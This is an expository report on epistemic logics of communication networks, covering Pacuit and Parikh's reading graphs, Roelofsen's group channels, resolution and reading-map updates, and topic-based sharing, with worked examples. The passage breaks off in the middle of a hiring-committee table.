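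In Pacuit and Parikh's example, a president can learn a fact from an intelligence officer only through the head of the agency. They write this as ¬K_Bush φ ∧ □(K_Bush φ → K_Goss φ), after George W. Bush and Porter Goss, who then headed the CIA. The formula means that Bush does not know φ and, whatever happens, will not know it unless Goss does.

Knowledge about other agents is less durable than knowledge about p. Before agent 2 has read anything, 2 knows that agent 1 does not know p, because 1 could have learned it only from 2. Once 2 has read p, 2 can no longer be sure of this, because 1 might have visited 2's site unnoticed. Agent 3 can never learn anything, because 3 reads nobody.

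Agents in the same graph can therefore differ greatly in what they can learn. Pacuit describes a tree in which agent 1 can read agents 2 and 4, and agent 2 can read agent 3. Agents 3 and 4 can learn nothing beyond what they started with. Agent 1 can eventually learn everything the others know, but anything from agent 3 must reach agent 2 first.

### Learning more than the message says

In the chain, agent 1 learned exactly what it read, but an agent who knows the graph can sometimes learn more. Suppose there are two atoms, p and q. Agent 2 starts with the value of p, agent 3 starts with the value of q, and the only edge lets agent 1 read agent 2. In fact p is true, and agent 1 reads "p or q" from agent 2.

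| p | q | Is "p or q" true? | Could 1 have read "p or q" from 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | yes |
| true | false | yes | yes |
| false | true | yes | no, because 2 could not have known it |
| false | false | no | no |

The message by itself rules out only the last row, but 1 can also rule out the third row because 2 has no way of finding out about q. If p were false, 2 would know that, but would not know whether "p or q" was true. So 2 can know "p or q" only by knowing p, and 1 concludes that p is true.

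Adding an edge that lets 2 read 3 allows more information to flow, but it makes the same message less informative to 1. In the third row, 2 could now have read q from 3 and then known "p or q". Agent 1 must allow for this possibility even if 2 never read 3, so 1 now learns from the message only that p or q is true.

Pacuit and Parikh separate these two sources of knowledge. They define surface knowledge as what follows from the atoms an agent started with and the formulas it has read. This is what the agent would know if it did not know the graph. The calculation starts with all the worlds that fit the agent's atoms and, each time the agent reads a formula, crosses out the worlds where it is false. They prove that agents know everything in their surface knowledge. Each formula was known to its source and was therefore true, so the actual world is never crossed out. The same holds in every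 situation that the agent cannot tell from the actual one, since the agent has read the same formulas there. Agents can also know things outside their surface knowledge, as the first version of the example shows.

One can also reason in the other direction and use what somebody knows to infer that an edge exists. Pacuit and Parikh describe a conference at which somebody asked Parikh where one of his papers would appear, and he could not remember. Rao Kosaraju, a computer scientist standing nearby, said that it would be in the *SIAM Journal of Computing*. "*You* were the referee!" said Parikh. He had inferred from Kosaraju's knowledge that there was an edge between Kosaraju and the journal's editor.

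### Why reading comes to an end

Reading the same formula from the same agent twice adds nothing. To prove this, Pacuit and Parikh keep only the first occurrence of each event, so "b, a, b, a, c" becomes "b, a, c". The shortened history is legal whenever the original is, because each source has still read everything it needed. The same formulas are also true after both histories, because any situation that an agent cannot distinguish from the original has a counterpart, built by removing or adding that agent's repeated readings, that it cannot distinguish from the shortened one. Visiting the same agent twice can still be useful, as it was when Cath went back to Anne for q, because reading a different formula is a different event.

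There are only finitely many different events if equivalent formulas count as one. A computer can therefore decide whether a formula is true in some model by checking every history without repetitions, so the logic is decidable. However, this method is too slow to be practical. With one atom there are four ground formulas (p, "not p", one that is always true and one that is always false), so two edges give eight events. These can form 109,601 sequences without repetitions, counting the illegal ones. With three atoms there are 256 ground formulas, so two edges give 512 events, and the number of sequences has more than a thousand digits.

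Pacuit and Parikh note that the procedure would be faster if agents could read only atoms, but this would also change the logic. Agents could then know "p or q" only by knowing p or knowing q, whereas agents who can read compound formulas can know "p or q" without knowing which is true.

There are finitely many events, so every legal history can be extended to a maximal one, in which every event that could legally happen has happened. After that, any further reading only repeats earlier events, and no formula changes its truth value. This makes □◇φ → ◇□φ valid. If φ can still become true whatever happens, then it can become true after a maximal history. Truth values no longer change at that point, so φ must already be true and must stay true.

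By the end of a maximal history, every agent has read everything its neighbours know about the world, including what they read from their own neighbours. Each agent therefore knows the ground formulas that were initially distributed knowledge among itself and the agents it can reach by following edges. It cannot learn more, because no agent within its reach ever has access to the other agents' atoms. In the chain, 1 can reach the whole group, 2 can reach only itself and 3, and 3 can reach only itself.

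Pacuit and Parikh strongly suspected that, in a given world, all maximal histories make the same formulas true. This is right for statements about who knows which ground formulas, but it can fail for knowledge about knowledge if the graph has a loop. Suppose 1 can read 2 and 4, 2 can read 1 and 3, and 3 can read 4. Only 4 starts with the value of p, which is true. There are five edges, and p can travel along all of them in different orders:

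| Step | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 reads p from 4 | 1 reads p from 4 |
| 2 | 2 reads p from 3 | 2 reads p from 1 |
| 3 | 1 reads p from 2 | 1 reads p from 2 |
| 4 | 1 reads p from 4 | 3 reads p from 4 |
| 5 | 2 reads p from 1 | 2 reads p from 3 |

In the first order, 1 does not yet know p when it reads p from 2. So 2 must have got p from 3 rather than from 1, and 1 therefore knows that 3 knows p. In the second order, 1 already knows p when it reads p from 2, and 2 may have got p from 1. Agent 1 therefore cannot tell whether 3 knows p, and no further reading will change that. Both histories are maximal once the agents have also read the trivial formula along every edge, which gives them no new information. So ◇□φ → □◇φ is false at the start when φ is "1 knows that 3 knows p", although Pacuit and Parikh expected the formula to be valid if their suspicion was right.

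### Knowledge that lasts

The axioms of Topologic remain true when agents read one another. Besides the usual axioms for knowledge, they include one that connects knowledge with reading, the cross axiom:

K_i □φ → □K_i φ

In words, if i knows that φ will stay true whatever anybody reads, then i will go on knowing φ whatever anybody reads. To prove the contrapositive, suppose that after some further reading, i considers possible a situation where φ is false. We can cut that situation's history back to a point where i had read exactly what i has read now. The shorter history is legal, since every initial part of a legal history is legal, and i cannot tell it from the present one. So i already considers possible a situation from which φ could become false, and therefore does not know □φ.

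Agents therefore never lose knowledge of ground formulas. If φ is ground, its truth value never changes, so knowing φ amounts to knowing □φ. In the argument about the chain, this fact justifies the assumption that agent 2 still knows p after agent 1 has read p.

The axiom depends on agents remembering everything they have read. If agent i could forget, the shortened history might differ from what i now remembers. Pacuit and Parikh left open which further axioms would complete the list for communication graphs.

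### Can the formulas reveal the graph?

In a chain, K_1 p → K_2 p holds because 1 has to go through 2. If 1 could also read 3 directly, 1 could learn p while 2 remained ignorant. Pacuit and Parikh use this difference to recover the graph from the formulas that are valid on it. Their theorem says that the graph has an edge from i to j if and only if the following formula is valid for every third agent l and every ground φ:

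K_j φ ∧ ¬K_l φ → ◇(K_i φ ∧ ¬K_l φ)

If j knows φ and l doesn't, then i can learn φ while l still doesn't know it. This is easy to prove if there is an edge from i to j. Agent i reads φ directly from j without l noticing, so what l knows about the world stays the same.

The 2005 paper proves only this direction, and the other is false as stated. Suppose agent 1 can read 2 and 3, both of them can read 4, and 1 cannot read 4 directly. Agent 1 can learn whatever 4 knows through 3 without informing 2, or through 2 without informing 3. The formula is therefore valid for each third agent even though there is no edge from 1 to 4. The other direction also fails with only two agents, because there is no third agent and the condition is met whether or not there is an edge.

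A small change repairs the theorem. Instead of considering third agents one at a time, require that i can learn φ while *all* of them remain ignorant:

(K_j φ and no third agent knows φ) → ◇(K_i φ and no third agent knows φ)

If there is an edge from i to j, direct reading makes this true as before. If there isn't, then in a model where p is true and only j starts with its value, i can learn p only by reading it from a third agent, who must know it first. So the valid formulas determine the graph, as Pacuit and Parikh claimed.

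### What depends on knowing the graph

Pacuit and Parikh assume that the graph is common knowledge. In *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures*, Apt, Witzel and Zvesper examined how much this assumption matters in a closely related model. Their players belong to groups, and each player can broadcast atoms to any group they are in.

The analysis begins with players who can send only facts that they knew from the start. Knowing the network then makes no difference to any formula without negation, but it can affect statements about ignorance. Suppose i, j and k can communicate only by addressing all three at once, and only k knows whether p is true. Before anyone has sent a message, i knows that j does not know p, because k could not have told j without i hearing it. If i did not know the network, i would have to allow for a private channel between j and k. Apt and colleagues show that not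 knowing the network is equivalent to common knowledge that every possible group has a channel, since any channel might exist.

Once players can forward what they have heard, the network also affects what i knows about others' knowledge. If a fact that only n knew reaches i through two intermediaries in a row, i can conclude that both of them know it. If it could have come through either of two intermediaries, i can conclude only that at least one of them knows it. Player i must know the network to draw either conclusion.

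In Pacuit and Parikh's logic, an agent's knowledge of the graph can also affect which ground facts it can infer, because agents can read compound formulas. In the example with "p or q", if agent 1 knew who started with which atoms but did not know the graph, it would have to allow for an edge from 2 to 3 and could no longer infer p.

Hidden edges are also a security problem. Pacuit and Parikh imagine that Ann reads something from Bob's site while Charles listens in, without Ann or Bob knowing that he can. Charles can then learn anything that Ann can learn from Bob. They suggest that cryptographic protocols are meant to keep such unwanted edges out of the graph. They also note that a source may want to publish only part of what it knows, which one could model by limiting the formulas that others can read from it.

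### What an agent cannot pass on

The restriction to ground formulas has a drawback that Pacuit and Parikh at first overlooked. Some statements about knowledge are stable, meaning that they stay true once they are true. "4 knows p" is stable, because agents don't forget facts about the world. According to a lemma in Pacuit's survey, which comes from an early version of the joint paper, if j knows a stable formula and i can reach j in the graph, then i can come to know the formula too.

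The published paper withdraws this claim and gives a counterexample. Suppose agent 1 can read 2, 2 can read 3 and 4, and both 3 and 4 can read 5, who knows p. Agent 4 reads p from 5, and then 2 reads p from 4, so 2 knows that 4 knows p. Agent 1 can read p from 2, but 2's site contains only facts about the world, so 1 can't tell whether 2 got p from 3 or from 4. Agent 1 can therefore know that 3 or 4 knows p, but not that 4 does.

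Pacuit and Parikh name the example after the Valerie Plame affair, in which a newspaper column revealed in 2003 that Plame was a covert CIA officer. The public knew what certain journalists had learned about her but not how they had learned it.

The obvious remedy is to let 2 say "4 knows p". In the logic that Wang, Sietsma and van Eijck present in *Logic of Information Flow on Communication Channels*, an agent can inform a group of any formula the agent knows, including formulas about what others know. Another line of work describes events without formulas. In *Communication Pattern Logic*, Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2022) describe a step only by who informs whom, whatever the information is.

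The logic also assumes, for simplicity, that reading a formula reveals nothing about why the reader chose it. Pacuit and Parikh give the example of an English student who has met with an adviser. The adviser may know a theorem of mathematical logic, and the rules of the graph would have allowed the student to read it. But people who hear about the meeting would reasonably assume that the two discussed something else. Pacuit and Parikh propose ranking histories by likelihood, which would give a weaker kind of knowledge that can be wrong.

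### What agents notice

Sources do not notice when they are read, so agent 2 in the chain can never find out whether agent 1 has read p. Pacuit and Parikh chose this assumption partly to keep the logic simple, but it also fits websites and spying. It fits conversation poorly, since people usually know what they have just told somebody.

Wang and colleagues treat what agents notice as a separate choice. In their model both the sender and the receivers of a message observe it, and there are four options for what an agent retains of the events it has observed:

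- which events they were, without their order;
- the order in which each of them first occurred;
- the full sequence, including repetitions;
- the full sequence, plus a tick of the clock for every event that the agent did not observe.

Each option lets agents tell apart at least as many histories as the one before it. Pacuit and Parikh use the third option, although in their logic an agent does not observe when another agent reads from it. Under the first option, agent 1 could not tell apart the two maximal histories in the graph with a loop, and would not know in either case whether agent 3 knows p.

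Clock ticks can let an agent infer a reading it could not observe. In the chain, suppose everyone hears a tick whenever somebody reads something, and nobody reads trivial formulas. After 2 has read p from 3, 2 hears a tick for an event it took no part in. The only possible explanation is that 1 has read p, so 2 now knows that 1 knows p.

### Channels between groups

Roelofsen proposed a more flexible kind of network in the same year as Pacuit and Parikh's work. His channels run from one group of agents to another. They point the way the message travels, opposite to the edges in this report. A telephone line is a channel from one person to another. An email address that a whole family shares is a channel to the family as a group, and nobody can use it to write privately to one member. Ordinary edges cannot express a channel to a group, because if two agents can both read a third, each reads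 separately and neither sees what the other has read.

A group can send φ only if the channel exists and φ is common knowledge among the senders. For a single sender, this is equivalent to Pacuit and Parikh's rule that the source must know φ. For larger groups, the requirement is much stricter. Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of q at the start, but neither q nor even p is common knowledge between them, so they would have to talk to each other before they could send either one as a group.

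Roelofsen treats "there is a channel from A to B" as an atom that can be true in some worlds and false in others. An agent can therefore be unsure whether a channel exists, and can learn about it from a message, since messages may contain any formula. Ordinary messages leave the network unchanged, but a reconfiguration can add a channel, remove it, or do either depending on which world is actual.

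He also treats unseen messages differently. In his model of a private message, everyone outside the conversation mistakenly believes that nothing has happened, whereas Pacuit and Parikh's agents are merely unsure, because they always allow for readings they did not see. After a private message in his model, recipients and outsiders have no possible situation in common. If a group includes both, its members together exclude every situation, so by the intersection definition the group has distributed knowledge of everything, including contradictions. This cannot happen in Pacuit and Parikh's logic, where agents know only truths.

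Roelofsen uses his networks to define what a group can achieve by talking. A group has the communicative power to bring about φ if some finite sequence of messages sent by its members or subgroups would make φ true. This resembles ◇φ, except that only the group may send messages. He says that a group has potential knowledge of φ if it can make φ *common* knowledge among its members.

Whether potential knowledge matches distributed knowledge depends on the network. If members can address the whole group publicly, and the model is finite and distinguishing, one announcement each is enough to leave only the worlds that none of them could exclude at the start. For ground formulas, potential knowledge is then the same as distributed knowledge. The two differ for three generals who can only send one another private messages. If one general knows p, the group has distributed knowledge of p from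 the start, and that general can tell the other two. But every message leaves one general believing that nothing has happened, so p never becomes common knowledge among the three.

The greater flexibility makes the logic harder to handle. Pacuit and Parikh have a decision procedure because their agents exchange only ground formulas, of which there are finitely many up to equivalence. Roelofsen's agents can send formulas about knowledge, nested to any depth, and he doubted that communicative power was decidable. He suggested limiting the number of messages and the depth of their formulas.

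## What does everyone know after agents share all they know?

Pacuit and Parikh's logic and Roelofsen's networks both model communication one sentence at a time. This is useful when it matters what somebody chose to say, but awkward when agents tell one another everything, because the model then needs a sentence that states everything an agent knows. Baltag and Smets point out that this sentence may be enormous or may not exist in the language. It is also hard to model what outsiders know. Suppose Anne's only information is a password, which could be any natural number, and Cath knows that Anne is sharing it with Bill. As far as Cath can tell, Anne may be sending any of infinitely many sentences, so a model built from sentences needs infinitely many possible events to describe one act of sharing.

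Other models change the indistinguishability relations directly, without representing the sentences agents exchange. An agent who receives everything another agent knows can exclude any world that either of them could exclude before.

### A meeting behind closed doors

Ågotnes and Wáng introduced the resolution operator R_G, which describes all members of G sharing everything they know with one another. This update replaces each member's relation with the intersection of all the members' relations and leaves everyone else's relation unchanged. R_G φ is true at a world if φ is true there after the update.

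In the story of Anne, Bill and Cath, p and q are both true in world 1, only p is true in world 2, only q is true in world 3, and neither is true in world 4. The table shows which worlds each person can't tell apart before and after Anne and Bill meet.

| Agent | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | {1}, {2} and {3, 4} |
| Bill | {1, 3, 4} and {2} | {1}, {2} and {3, 4} |
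| Cath | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

If world 1 is actual, Anne and Bill both know q after the meeting. If p is false, they both know it is false but still don't know whether q is true.

The relations change in all four worlds because Anne and Bill would have met whichever world was actual. So the meeting is no evidence about p or q, and Cath still doesn't know whether either is true. But after the meeting, it is true in every world that if p is true, Anne knows whether q is true. Before the meeting, this was false in worlds 1 and 2. Cath therefore learns this, although she heard nothing that Anne and Bill said.

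Ågotnes and Wáng compare this to a meeting in a closed room, where everybody can see that the group is meeting but outsiders don't learn what its members learn. If Cath could have missed the meeting, she would have to allow for the possibility that Anne still doesn't know q. Balbiani and colleagues developed an asynchronous version of the logic for such cases. They also note that agents in the original logic have no memory. The model keeps only the relations that the meetings produce, so two series of meetings that produce the same relations leave everyone in the same position.

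### Why the members' knowledge becomes common

After the meeting, Anne and Bill have the same relation. Common knowledge depends on chains that can mix Anne's links with Bill's, but these are now the same links. A single link can also replace any two consecutive links, so a chain from the actual world reaches only worlds that Anne's relation already links to it. Therefore, if Anne knows φ after the meeting, Bill knows it too, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

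The same argument works for any group. A group has distributed knowledge of a ground formula φ before its members share everything if and only if φ is common knowledge among them afterwards. Common knowledge of φ is much stronger than each member learning φ. Two of Pacuit and Parikh's agents can both learn q and each remain unsure whether the other knows it, because they read unnoticed. At the meeting, every member knows that all the others are present and sharing everything.

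For statements about knowledge, the equivalence fails in both directions. At world 1, Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of the Moore sentence "q is true and Anne does not know q", but the meeting makes it false. Conversely, "Anne knows q" is false at world 1 before the meeting, so it can't be distributed knowledge, but afterwards it is common knowledge between Anne and Bill. Ågotnes and Wáng give a condition that works for every formula:

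R_G C_G φ ↔ D_G R_G φ

In words, φ will be common knowledge in G after the members share everything if and only if they have distributed knowledge beforehand that φ will be true afterwards. They have this distributed knowledge exactly when φ would be true after the meeting in every world that no member can exclude. At world 1, the only such world is world 1 itself. "Anne knows q" would be true there after the meeting, so it would become common knowledge, but the Moore sentence would be false and so would not.

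### Letting each agent read different sources

Two meetings in a row can have a result that no single meeting could, because everyone who attends a single meeting leaves with the same information. Suppose Anne and Bill meet first, and then Bill and Cath. Bill takes Anne's information to the second meeting, so he and Cath end up with everybody's information, while Anne has only her own and Bill's. If the meetings happen in the opposite order, Anne and Bill end up with everybody's information, while Cath has only her own and Bill's.

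Baltag and Smets's reading maps are more flexible because each agent a has its own set of sources, written α(a) for a reading map α. The update replaces a's relation with the intersection of the relations of everyone in α(a). All agents read at the same time, so they get what their sources knew just before the event. Castañeda and colleagues use the same update in *Communication Pattern Logic*.

| Event | Anne reads | Bill reads | Cath reads |
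|---|---|---|---|
| Anne and Bill share with each other | Anne, Bill | Anne, Bill | Cath |
| Bill tells everybody all he knows | Anne, Bill | Bill | Bill, Cath |
| Cath reads Anne and Bill | Anne | Bill | Anne, Bill, Cath |

Baltag and Smets call these events semi-public, because it is common knowledge who reads whom but not what they find out. Consent makes no difference to the model. If a hacker copies Bill's files and publicly boasts about it, everyone's knowledge changes in the same way as if Bill had given the hacker access.

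They illustrate the event in the second row with a model of four worlds, which we can again picture as two coins. Anne has seen one coin, Bill has seen the other, and Cath knows only whether the two match. Any two of them could work out how both coins landed by pooling what they know. When Bill tells everybody all he knows, Anne and Cath learn both results. Bill still knows only the result of his own coin, because he has received no information from the others.

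An agent may also read a number. *The Logic of Data Access and Data Exchanges* (Baltag and Smets, 2026) describes Alice and Bob, who each see only their own number. Both numbers are whole and at least 0, and it is common knowledge that they differ by 1. Suppose Alice has 2 and Bob has 3. If Alice reads Bob, she learns his number, but he learns nothing about hers.

Suppose that instead of reading, they are repeatedly asked "Do you know each other's number?" and answer truthfully, publicly and at the same time. The first time, both say no, which shows that neither has 0. The second time, both say no again, which tells Alice that Bob doesn't have 1, because if he did, he would have known that she had 2. The third time, Alice says that she knows Bob's number. Bob says no, but her answer tells him that she has 2, because she would not have known his number if she had 4. The conversation takes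 three rounds and informs both of them, whereas one reading informs only Alice.

### What a group will know after the event

Write [α]φ for "φ will be true after the event α", and α(B) for the set of all agents whom at least one member of B reads. Baltag and Smets give a law for calculating what a group will know after the event from what agents know before it:

[α]D_B φ ↔ D_α(B) [α]φ

It follows from the definitions in five steps:

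1. [α]D_B φ is true at a world w if D_B φ is true at w after the update.
2. This means that, after the update, φ is true in every world that the new relations of all the members of B link to w.
3. The new relation of each member b is the intersection of the old relations of everyone in α(b). The worlds in step 2 are therefore those that the old relations of everyone in α(B) link to w.
4. Saying that φ is true in one of these worlds after the update is the same as saying that [α]φ is true there before it.
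5. So [α]D_B φ is true at w if and only if [α]φ is true in every world that nobody in α(B) can exclude before the event. This is the definition of D_α(B) [α]φ.

If B contains only b, the law becomes [α]K_b φ ↔ D_α(b) [α]φ. In a resolution, every member of G reads all of G, so the law gives Ågotnes and Wáng's condition. If φ is a ground formula, the event doesn't change whether φ is true, so b knows φ after the event if and only if b's sources, including b, have distributed knowledge of φ before it.

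To evaluate statements about other people's knowledge, we can apply the law repeatedly from the outside in. Suppose world 1 is the actual world, Cath reads Anne and Bill, and they read nobody else. Will Cath know that Anne knows q?

- The formula to check is [α]K_Cath K_Anne q.
- Cath reads all three, so this is equivalent to D_{Anne, Bill, Cath} [α]K_Anne q.
- Anne reads only herself, so this is equivalent to D_{Anne, Bill, Cath} K_Anne q.

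Together, the three can exclude every world except world 1. Anne doesn't know q in that world before the event, so the formula is false. If all three read one another, the last line becomes D_{Anne, Bill, Cath} D_{Anne, Bill, Cath} q, which is true.

Similar laws move [α] past "not" and "and", and remove it when it stands directly before an atom. We can therefore answer any question about the event by checking a formula in the original model, as long as the question doesn't involve common knowledge. No such law exists for common knowledge in general, because a chain of links after the event may mix intersections for different sets of sources. Baltag and Smets solve this by adding an operator for common distributed knowledge.

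Proof rules can also deal with common knowledge. To prove that φ will be common knowledge in B, one looks for a statement η that guarantees φ after the event and spreads along links, meaning that if η is true in one world, it is true in every world linked to it. Ågotnes and Wáng's rule for resolution requires η to spread along all the links that members of B had before the meeting. Baltag and Smets think this rule is too weak to prove every valid formula. Their own general rule requires η to spread only along each member's remaining links, which is enough because common knowledge after the event depends only on those links.

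However, the special version they print for resolution is unsound. It checks only the links that the sources of all B's members have in common, so it misses links that belong to just one member. Suppose η is "Anne knows p" and nobody shares anything. Anne's own links never lead from a world where she knows p to one where she doesn't, so η passes the test. The rule can then be used to prove that anything Anne knows is common knowledge between her and Bill.

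Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, extends reading maps so that agents can also read what a group commonly knows. In his example, Bob and Carter are a team in a game with 52 cards. They hold 25 cards each and share one more that both have seen. Alice has the remaining card. She looks at the shared card, and Bob and Carter look at hers. Alice then knows where two cards are, while Bob and Carter can work out the position of every card by elimination. In Shi's logic, whenever Alice reads what the pair commonly know while both of them read her, anything she knows afterwards is common knowledge between them.

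### Epistemic superiority

An agent has epistemic superiority over another if it knows everything the other knows. Baltag and Smets write b ⪯ a, "b knows at least as much as a", if every world b considers possible is one a considers possible too. The superiority is strict if a doesn't also know at least as much as b. The same definitions apply to groups, using their distributed knowledge.

Superiority can depend on which world is actual. In world 2, before anyone communicates, Bill considers only world 2 possible, while Anne considers worlds 1 and 2 possible, so Bill is superior to Anne. In world 1, each can exclude a world that the other can't, so neither is superior. One of Baltag and Smets's axioms implies that an agent who knows at least as much as another always knows this. The less informed agent may not know it. For example, in world 2, Anne doesn't know that Bill is superior, because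 she can't tell world 2 from world 1.

The definition compares worlds rather than formulas, which can matter when the language is limited. In the earlier example, Anne and Bill each saw one coin and could only say whether the coins matched. They knew exactly the same formulas, but neither knew at least as much as the other in Baltag and Smets's sense, because each could exclude a world that the other couldn't.

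Reading creates superiority according to a simple law:

[α](B ⪯ C) ↔ α(B) ⪯ α(C)

If Cath reads Anne while Anne reads nobody else, Cath will know at least as much as Anne, because Cath's sources include all of Anne's. This can fail if Anne reads Bill at the same moment. In world 1, Anne then learns q, while Cath learns only p, because Cath gets only what Anne knew before the event.

### Four agents in a ring

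Repeated reading is easiest to follow in a ring. Suppose agent 1 can read agent 2, agent 2 can read agent 3, agent 3 can read agent 4, and agent 4 can read agent 1. Each agent starts out knowing the value of a different atom, and in each round every agent reads the next one. The table shows whose information each agent has.

| Agent | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
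|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In round 2, agent 1 reads agent 2 again and also gets agent 3's information, because agent 2 read agent 3 in round 1. In general, if event α happens and then event β, agent a has the information of everyone in α(β(a)), because in β, a reads the agents in β(a), who already have whatever they read in α. Baltag and Smets call this the composition law. It lets us replace any series of semi-public readings with a single one.

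After k rounds, each agent has its own information and that of the next k agents around the ring. Another round adds one more agent's information, because each agent reads the next one, which has information from one place further along. Four agents therefore need exactly three rounds, since after two, agent 1 still doesn't know the value of agent 4's atom.

After round 2, three agents know the value of each atom, but no atom's value is common knowledge among all four. After round 3, all four agents have the same relation, as if they had held a single meeting. Every ground formula that was distributed knowledge among them at the start is then common knowledge.

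The same reasoning works for any strongly connected graph, where every agent can reach every other by following edges. After k rounds in which everyone reads all their neighbours, an agent has the information of exactly the agents it can reach in at most k steps. Everyone has all the information once k equals the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from one agent to another by the shortest path. For four agents, the diameter is 1 if everyone can read everyone, 2 in a ring where neighbours can read each other, and 3 in the one-way ring. A one-way ring is the slowest case for any number of agents n, and takes n − 1 rounds.

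Fewer rounds than the diameter may be enough if agents' information overlaps. Suppose Anne, Bill and Cath have the information about the two coins, and Anne reads Bill, Bill reads Cath and Cath reads Anne. The diameter is 2, but everyone knows both results after one round, because any two of them together have enough information.

Computer scientists have similar results for networks that work in synchronous rounds. *Almost Global Problems in the LOCAL Model* (2018) states that in an undirected network, after t rounds, a node can have all the information within distance t and none from farther away. *A Topological Perspective on Distributed Network Algorithms* (2019) considers directed networks in which every process knows the whole graph. It proves that if any algorithm can solve a task in r rounds, so can flooding, in which processes keep passing on everything they have. So four agents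 in a one-way ring cannot all learn everything in two rounds, whatever messages they send.

If a hub reads every agent and every agent reads the hub, the graph has a diameter of 2. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies the same definitions to systems of AI agents. Banu treats two states as indistinguishable to an agent if its input wires carry the same values in both, and intersects the agents' indistinguishability relations to get distributed knowledge. A hub that receives every worker's output knows whatever those outputs jointly determine, but the workers don't learn it unless the hub sends it back.

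If the graph is not strongly connected, agents eventually get the information of everyone they can reach, as they do in Pacuit and Parikh's logic. But public rounds also determine what agents know about one another. In the earlier graph with a loop, agent 1 might never find out whether agent 3 knew p, depending on the order in which the agents read p. If everyone reads their neighbours in public rounds, agent 1 learns p from agent 4 in the first round and knows that agent 3 has also read agent 4.

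These results assume that the graph stays the same. *Agreement in Directed Dynamic Networks* (2012) gives an example with four processes that can all reach one another directly in round 1 but form a ring in rounds 2 and 3. Information that starts to spread in round 1 reaches all four processes in that round, but information that starts in round 2 has not reached every process by the end of round 3.

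## What changes when sharing is partial, uncertain or unseen?

In the meetings and rounds described so far, agents shared everything they knew, every message arrived, and everybody could see who was sharing with whom. Real agents withhold some of what they know, lose messages, and communicate without others noticing.

### Sharing only what bears on a topic

In *Topic-Based Communication Between Agents*, Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada let a group of agents speak publicly, but only about one topic, which can be any formula χ. If the speakers shared everything, they would remove, for all listeners, every link between two worlds that at least one speaker can tell apart. When they speak only about χ, they remove such a link only if χ is true in one world and false in the other.

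The story of Anne, Bill and Cath shows how much depends on the topic. As before, p and q are both true in world 1, only p in world 2, only q in world 3 and neither in world 4. The table lists the worlds each person considers possible when world 1 is actual.

| Conversation | Anne | Bill | Cath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bill speaks about p | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
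| Bill speaks about q | 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Anne and Bill speak about q | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Anne and Bill share everything publicly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bill doesn't know whether q is true, but he can tell world 1 from world 2, and q is true only in world 1. So when he speaks about q, Anne loses her link between these worlds and learns q, but when he speaks about p, she keeps the link because p is true in both. If Anne and Bill both speak about q, everybody learns q, but Bill and Cath do not learn p.

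A general law predicts these results. A group G will know φ after a conversation about χ if and only if it meets two conditions beforehand:

- G and the speakers together have distributed knowledge that φ will be true.
- G alone could infer that φ will be true if somebody told it whether χ is true.

In the fourth row, Bill meets both conditions for q. For p he meets only the first, because he can't infer p from q.

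In the fourth row, Bill knows q in world 1 but doesn't know that he knows it. He still considers world 3 possible, and in world 3 he would consider world 4 possible, where q is false. This can happen because the update removes links pair by pair, so the remaining links need not form an equivalence relation. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada accept this and drop the requirement that agents always know what they know. They point out that philosophers have long doubted that requirement. A conversation about a topic can therefore make an agent lose this kind of introspection, which public announcements preserve.

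This difference concerns update expressivity, the range of changes that an operation can make to a model. Conversations do not increase ordinary expressivity, the range of properties of a model that formulas can describe, because any formula about what will be true after a conversation has an equivalent in the plain logic of distributed knowledge. The same is true of formulas about public announcements and about arrow updates, which are lists of instructions to keep a link if certain formulas are true at its two ends.

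As updates, however, conversations are incomparable with both announcements and arrow updates. No conversation can reveal a fact that the agents don't know even when they pool their knowledge, but an announcement from outside the group can, and an arrow update can imitate that announcement. Unlike an arrow update, a conversation can treat two worlds differently even when the same formulas are true in both, if a speaker can distinguish only one of them from the actual world.

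### Choosing what to talk about

Suppose Anne and Bill want Bill to learn q in front of Cath without Cath learning it. They can do this by talking about p. Bill knows that p implies q, so he can infer q from p. Cath also learns p, but she still considers world 2 possible, where q is false.

No topic of public conversation lets Anne and Bill both learn q while Cath remains ignorant of it. Anne would have to lose the link between worlds 1 and 2, and Bill the link between worlds 1 and 4. A public conversation removes the same links for everybody, so Cath would lose both too. She would then consider at most worlds 1 and 3 possible, and q is true in both. A series of public conversations fails for the same reason, so Anne and Bill need a private channel.

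To express such questions, Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada add an operator meaning "whatever topic these agents talk about". This makes the language strictly more expressive, but it also makes formulas harder to check. Checking a formula in a finite model takes polynomial time when the topic is fixed, but is PSPACE-complete with the new operator, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

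In a given model, topics that are true in the same worlds have the same effect, so the computer only has to try each set of worlds, not infinitely many topics. Four worlds have 16 such sets, which give at most eight different conversations for each group of speakers, because talking about "not χ" has the same effect as talking about χ. But the number of sets doubles with each additional world.

### Agents who learn only what they ask about

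So far, only the speakers have selected what to share. Baltag, Boddy and Smets argue in *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology* that listeners also select what they take in, and that distributed knowledge therefore overstates what a group can achieve.

In Baltag and colleagues' model, every agent has a set of questions and knows only answers to those questions. An agent who hears something new takes in only the part that is relevant to its questions, a principle they call Selective Learning. They measure a group's "epistemic potential" by what its members can come to know jointly after sharing everything and filtering what they hear. This usually lies between common knowledge, which leaves out what the members could still tell one another, and distributed knowledge, which leaves out the filtering.

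Their main example is a hiring committee. Alan, a philosopher, knows the candidates' scores for references and philosophy. Betty, a logician, knows their scores for references and logic. The candidate with the higher total is the better one.

| Candidate | References | Philosophy | Logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mary | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

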